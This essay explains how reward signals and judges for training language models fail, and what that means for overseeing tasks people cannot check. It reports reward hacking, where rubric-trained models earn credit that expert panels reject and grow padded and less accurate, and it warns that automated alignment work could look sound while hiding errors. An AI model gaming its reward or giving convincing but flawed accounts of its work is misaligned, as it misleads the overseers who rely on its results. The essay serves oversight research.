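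SARL can also train on open-ended requests. On WildBench, a set of real user requests that a model judge scores, SARL raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.9 to 39.0, while EMPO lowered it slightly to 29.2. SARL's gain was 9.1 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 5.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 with Claude Sonnet 5, though scores from different judges aren't strictly comparable.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, each with a weight. A judge model reads the response and marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0). In the form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives,

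reward = Σ wₖ·sₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k. A rubric for the car-wash question might give one point each for comparing times, mentioning fuel and mentioning exercise, and three points for stating that the car has to be there. A one-line answer that recommends driving for this reason scores 3/6. A long answer that covers the first three points and recommends walking also scores 3/6. If a model that makes the usual mistake writes the rubric, it will probably leave out the last criterion. The long wrong answer then scores 3/3 and the short right one scores 0.

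In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how such training goes wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to score its responses against rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same responses with the same rubrics. The panel's members agreed with human medical and science graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. They scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights met and unmet criteria equally.

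Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. The table shows the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Questions | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The weak judge's most common mistake was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in similar proportions.

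The second finding is more serious because better judging doesn't fix the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), much less concise (−2.91) and worse overall (−1.02).

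This is probably because 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something. It's much easier to list the facts that a good answer should contain than every way in which it could be wrong, misleading or padded. During training, responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is a correlation, and models made both judgements, so human readers might have minded the length less, though the drop in accuracy would be harder to excuse.

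A training team can detect some of this without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the model the rubric in its prompt, had it write responses, and measured how much less likely it was to write those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy rubrics it can't see. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a team could use it to decide when to stop training. But the panel also used the rubrics to score responses, so the gap can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubrics.

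Proposed fixes have the same limit. *Rubric Dropout*, as described in *RubricArmor* (2026), removes a random subset of the criteria at every step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* itself repairs defects in rubrics before training. Removing criteria at random can't add the missing one about the car, and a repair can add it only if whoever makes the repair notices that it is missing.

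### Judges without a rubric

A general-purpose judge reads a response and scores it, or picks the better of two. It can penalise faults that no rubric lists, as the panel did with the padded medical answers. How often its judgements match people's depends heavily on the task. The three models that Hossain and colleagues found right 92 per cent of the time on RewardBench averaged only 71 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of response pairs labelled for safety and helpfulness.

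A judge also tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Suppose a judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, all of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on the other 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, as Kim and colleagues measured, the judge accepts 12 wrong answers and gives the model a score of 72 instead of 60. Every judge they tested inflated the scores of weaker models. Stronger models scored too low, because the judges rejected correct answers to questions they would have got wrong themselves.

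A different kind of judge may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, using human ratings as the standard. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. Both kinds of judge may apply criteria too literally, or the human raters may have followed conventions they never wrote down.

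A judge can be expected to do better than the model it judges, even if the two are copies, because models often notice a problem and carry on regardless. On the impossible tasks that Wu and colleagues collected, GLM-5.1 avoided the trap on 27 per cent of questions, but on another 44 per cent it recognised the trap and helped with the task anyway. As a judge it would only have to recognise the trap, so it might catch the mistake on up to 71 per cent of the questions. A judge could also do better on the car wash question, especially if it is prompted to check whether the advice would achieve the person's goal. But a judge can also apply a hidden requirement where it doesn't belong, as happened when Li and colleagues told a judge what the requirement was.

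| Reward | Labels needed | Problems it reaches | Source of independence | Known failure | Could it catch "walk"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR | Reference answers | Fairly short answers in any wording | The reference | Teaches errors in the reference | Yes |
| EMPO | None | Answers short enough to group | None | Reinforces a wrong majority | No |
| Cross-Model Entropy | None | Any text | A second model | Rewards mistakes that both models make | Only if the second model favours driving |
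| SARL | None | Reasoning with many steps | A fixed formula that ignores the answer | Rewards well-organised wrong answers | No |
| Rubric with a judge | Criteria for each question | Any text | The author of the criteria and the judge | Rewards long answers that cover the list | Yes, if a criterion mentions the car |
| General-purpose judge | None, but labelled examples to test it | Any text | The judge model | Accepts mistakes it would make itself | Only if the judge notices the car |

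## What this means for overseeing harder tasks

After training, people still have to decide whether to trust a model's work. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people can't reliably judge without help. The usual idea is to give the supervisor help, such as a proof checker, a second model that looks for faults, two models that argue opposite sides, or a way to divide the work into pieces small enough to judge.

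Suppose a town of 50,000 people asks a model how much water its reservoir should hold in 20 years' time. The model assumes that the population grows by 1 per cent a year, that each person uses 150 litres a day and that the reservoir should hold 60 days' supply:

50,000 × 1.01²⁰ × 150 × 60 ≈ 549 million litres

With growth of 2 per cent the answer is 669 million litres, and a program would confirm either figure. A local engineer can judge whether 60 days is enough, but nobody can be sure about the growth rate. A second model helps only if it detects bad assumptions that the engineer misses, and the engineer cannot easily check whether it does.

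### Good scores and unsound work

Work like this is correct only if the part a program can check and the part it can't are both correct. If the two parts have probabilities a and b of being correct, and their errors are independent, the whole is correct with probability a·b. If a rises from 0.80 to 0.99 while b stays at 0.40, the score on a test of the checkable part rises by 19 percentage points, but the share of work that is correct as a whole rises only from 32 to about 40 per cent.

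In practice, a and b probably rise together to some extent. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics with a verifier improved performance on open-ended requests less than half as much as training on chat did.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

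With almost no human help, the agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

In one project, an agent tried to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data stopped resembling its training data. The agent tested six statistics based on the model's internal state, found no advantage in them, and concluded that the model's internals offered no useful signal. A program can confirm that each of the six failed, but the inference from six failures to a general rule was unsound, and no program checked it.

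Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, so even AI researchers had underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced nearly all the same failures, though stronger models have come out since.

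### Tests with the same gap

A benchmark could reveal this kind of weakness if it contained the right tasks. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks that are easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. People who build benchmarks want automatic marking for the same reasons as people who build training sets, so they tend to leave out the same problems.

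The invented pool of 70 standard and 30 other problems shows how misleading this can be. After filtering, standard problems made up 92 per cent of the pool. Suppose further training makes a model better at standard problems and worse at the others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on standard problems | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy on other problems | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Score on a test with the filtered mix | 90.4% | 93.3% |
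| Accuracy on the original pool | 78.5% | 78.3% |

The test score rises by almost three points, while accuracy on the original pool falls slightly. Adding more problems in the same filtered mix would make the score more precise but just as misleading.

### Overseers with the same gap

A model that oversees another model has usually had similar training. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of model judges from different companies overlap heavily. A weakness caused by shared training methods would be a plausible cause.

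*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this worry to alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Developers may come to rely on AI systems for much of this research. The paper warns that important parts of it are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither the humans nor the AI systems notice. The developers would then fail to align their next system while believing that they had succeeded. The paper sets aside sabotage by the AI systems and the possibility that nobody finds a solution.

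That claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and Kirgis and colleagues have some evidence for and against it. Their agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the human experts' objections, including the one about generalising from six statistics, but the paper was still submitted with that fault.

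The reviewer listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed the research. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools. Because both papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises quality or would reject any paper.

### Learning from easier tasks

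If skills learned on easier tasks carried over to harder ones, people would not need to check every hard task. This is plausible because a model may have already learned how to do the hard task from its initial training text, so later training would only have to draw out that ability. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one, so a judge trained on easy cases might still work on hard ones.

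Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment on this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which stood in for a human supervising a system that knows more. Their measure was

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on true answers. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, a training method that let the student trust its own confident answers recovered close to 80 per cent. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, ordinary training on the weak labels recovered only about 10 per cent.

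Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that training on easy questions usually gave models 70 to 100 per cent of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard questions gave. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a judge on the easier levels of the MATH collection and successfully used it to pick out and reward solutions to problems from the harder levels.

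These are real successes, but the researchers could measure them only because they had answers to the hard questions. A hard science question with a known answer is much like an easy one, but choosing a growth rate for a town is a different kind of task from multiplying by it. Of the tasks tested, chatbot preferences came closest to being uncheckable, and the result there was by far the weakest.

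Wilson and colleagues found that a teacher's scattered errors largely cancel during training, but errors in a common direction don't. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors might be easier for a future model to imitate than GPT-2's errors were for GPT-4. If every engineer who labels reservoir plans assumes 1 per cent growth, a student model could learn that assumption as easily as anything else.

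More recently, AI agents have taken over some of these experiments. Kirgis and colleagues list one from 2026 in which agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, and did better than a limited human baseline. The agents could make progress on their own because a program scored every attempt against known answers. But the method is meant for work that can't be checked this way, and whether it carries over to such work is still an open question.

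### Two studies of AI doing safety research

Two studies from August 2026 give very different impressions of how much safety research AI can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work on ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The agents devised training methods and data for small open models, and tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability.

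The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

The researchers had to get their methods right on their first attempt, so part of the agents' advantage probably came from being able to try something and check the score. Agents can have this advantage on any task with a score. The extra tests are good evidence that the agents hadn't just fitted their methods to particular benchmarks, but they can't detect failures that nobody has built a test for.

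*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, which have no such score. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their ratings. The benchmark kept 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the final labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

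Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60 per cent. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often, so it is not certain that Fable 5 was better than chance. Its gap from the human figure is less likely to be due to chance, because a model with a true agreement rate of 77 per cent would match the labels on 55 or fewer pairs less than once in 1,000 tries.

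The labels record which proposal experts preferred, but nobody ran the proposed research to see which would have worked. A model with better judgement than the experts would therefore lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the human raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model wrote little and had no web search. Both might do better with more time.

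The studies differ in their tasks as well as in checkability, so checkability may not explain the whole difference between them. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked for a method and allowed time to develop it, while Baig and colleagues asked for a quick verdict. A cleaner comparison would have models and people predict which of the ten-failure methods would work before anyone ran them, then check the predictions against the benchmark results.

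### Is the gap growing?

The same disagreement exists about AI progress in general. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They also report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

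Models can improve at a task and still do it badly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models were asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

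In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The piece announces a new research organisation, and its evidence is the pair of rejected papers from the Kirgis et al. study, which all three also worked on.

The two positions are compatible. If success on checkable tasks rises from 20 to 80 per cent while success on open-ended ones rises from 5 to 15 per cent, models are improving at both and the gap has grown from 15 points to 65. To show that this is happening, somebody has to measure both kinds of task at two dates. Two papers that agents wrote in one summer provide data on open-ended work from only one date, so they are decent evidence that the gap is large but very little evidence that it is growing.

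Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* comes closer to a comparison over time. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are hard to verify. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but had too little early data to be confident of that. WeirdML is also scored automatically, so if the result holds, the difference may depend more on what companies choose to train for than on what a program can score.

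*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. If so, the delay is getting longer. But much office work is still checkable, and it differs from benchmarks in many ways, including missing context and vague instructions. The ratio therefore measures how messy real work is, and checkability is only one part of that.

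### Reporting what a check covered

Developers could publish coverage next to each score. In the reservoir estimate, the program checks only the last of five steps.

| Step | Checked by the program? | What else could reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the town wants | No | Asking the town |
| Population growth of 1 per cent | No | Later population counts |
| 150 litres per person per day | No | Water meters |
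| 60 days' supply | No | Records of past droughts |
| Multiplication | Yes | |

Coverage is 1/5, or 20 per cent. A reader who sees "99 per cent correct, 20 per cent coverage" is much less likely to trust the reservoir plan than one who sees only "99 per cent correct".

The percentage is easy to inflate, though. Counting the multiplication as three steps raises coverage to 3/7, or 43 per cent, without checking anything more. The percentage also gives every step equal weight, although a wrong growth rate could cost the town more than any other mistake. The list of unchecked steps is therefore more useful than the percentage, and developers should publish both.

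Similar habits are forming for tests of long, realistic tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that evaluators specify what they want to measure, document every human intervention, analyse and release the logs, monitor runs as they happen, do dry runs and report costs. In its first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The store's acceptance is an outside check that the app meets Apple's requirements, but it doesn't show that the app is useful.

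### Spending human judgement where programs can't help

Programs can mark arithmetic answers with almost no compute, so people's time is better spent marking answers to problems that no program covers. Estimating a success rate of about 40 per cent on these problems to within five points takes roughly 370 labelled answers. If a developer selects such problems directly, people have to mark only those 370, but if the developer draws answers at random from the filtered mix, where only 8 per cent are of this kind, they have to mark about 4,500.

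Human labels are noisy on such problems. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Careful expert review is better but slow. In Kirgis and colleagues' own study, it took days per paper, so they could cover only two.

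The method behind TASTE uses discussion, then a filter for confidence, to produce labels that people agree on more. But the filter removes pairs that experts were unsure about, so the hardest judgements are still left out, now because people can't mark them rather than because code and proof checkers can't. A developer could keep those pairs and record the disagreement, which would at least show how common such pairs are.

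### Separating the unchecked part

A model can also present its assumptions separately from its calculation. For the reservoir, it would give the formula, the three assumed numbers and the answer for several growth rates. The program checks the arithmetic, so the engineer can spend the available time on the growth rate.

The engineer should write down an estimate before looking at the model's, because agreement is weak evidence when both estimates start from the same reading of the problem. Even then, the engineer can check only the assumptions that somebody has written down. If the pipes lose a fifth of the water and neither estimate accounts for leaks, the list of assumptions will still look complete.

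Comparing answers to related questions can catch some of the remaining errors. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models on whether their answers are consistent with each other, often without any known right answer. A pair of answers scores 0 if it is consistent and −1 if it isn't. For example, the model could size the reservoir twice, with the mayor saying in only one version that she wants a big one. A larger figure in that version would show that the model had chosen an assumption to please her. However, a model that always assumes 1 per cent growth passes the test. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made sycophancy worse.

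### Waiting for the outcome

Some judgements that nobody can check today can be checked later. The town can learn about its growth rate well before the 20 years are up. After five years, 1 per cent growth gives about 52,600 people and 2 per cent gives about 55,200, a difference that a population count should detect. The developer can then reward the better forecast, or at least learn which model to trust with the next one.

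*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses this idea to test research judgement. It counts a paper's citations over fixed periods, fits a straight line and ranks papers by the slope. A paper with 4, 9, 15 and 20 citations after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months gains about 1.8 a month. Models then have to predict which approaches will do well. The test needs no expert labels, but citations also depend on fashion and on how well known the authors are, so a model could score well by learning what is popular.

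Another weakness of late outcomes is that the decision itself can change them. If the town builds the smaller reservoir and then restricts new housing because water is short, the population may grow by 1 per cent and make the low forecast look right. Developers can avoid both this problem and the wait by testing models on outcomes that people already know but the models have never seen. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar with questions from unpublished papers, whose authors had already spent months finding out what worked.

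A bad reservoir forecast costs money, but the town can build more storage. The same approach is much riskier for alignment research, where an undetected error might first show up in the behaviour of a system already in use.
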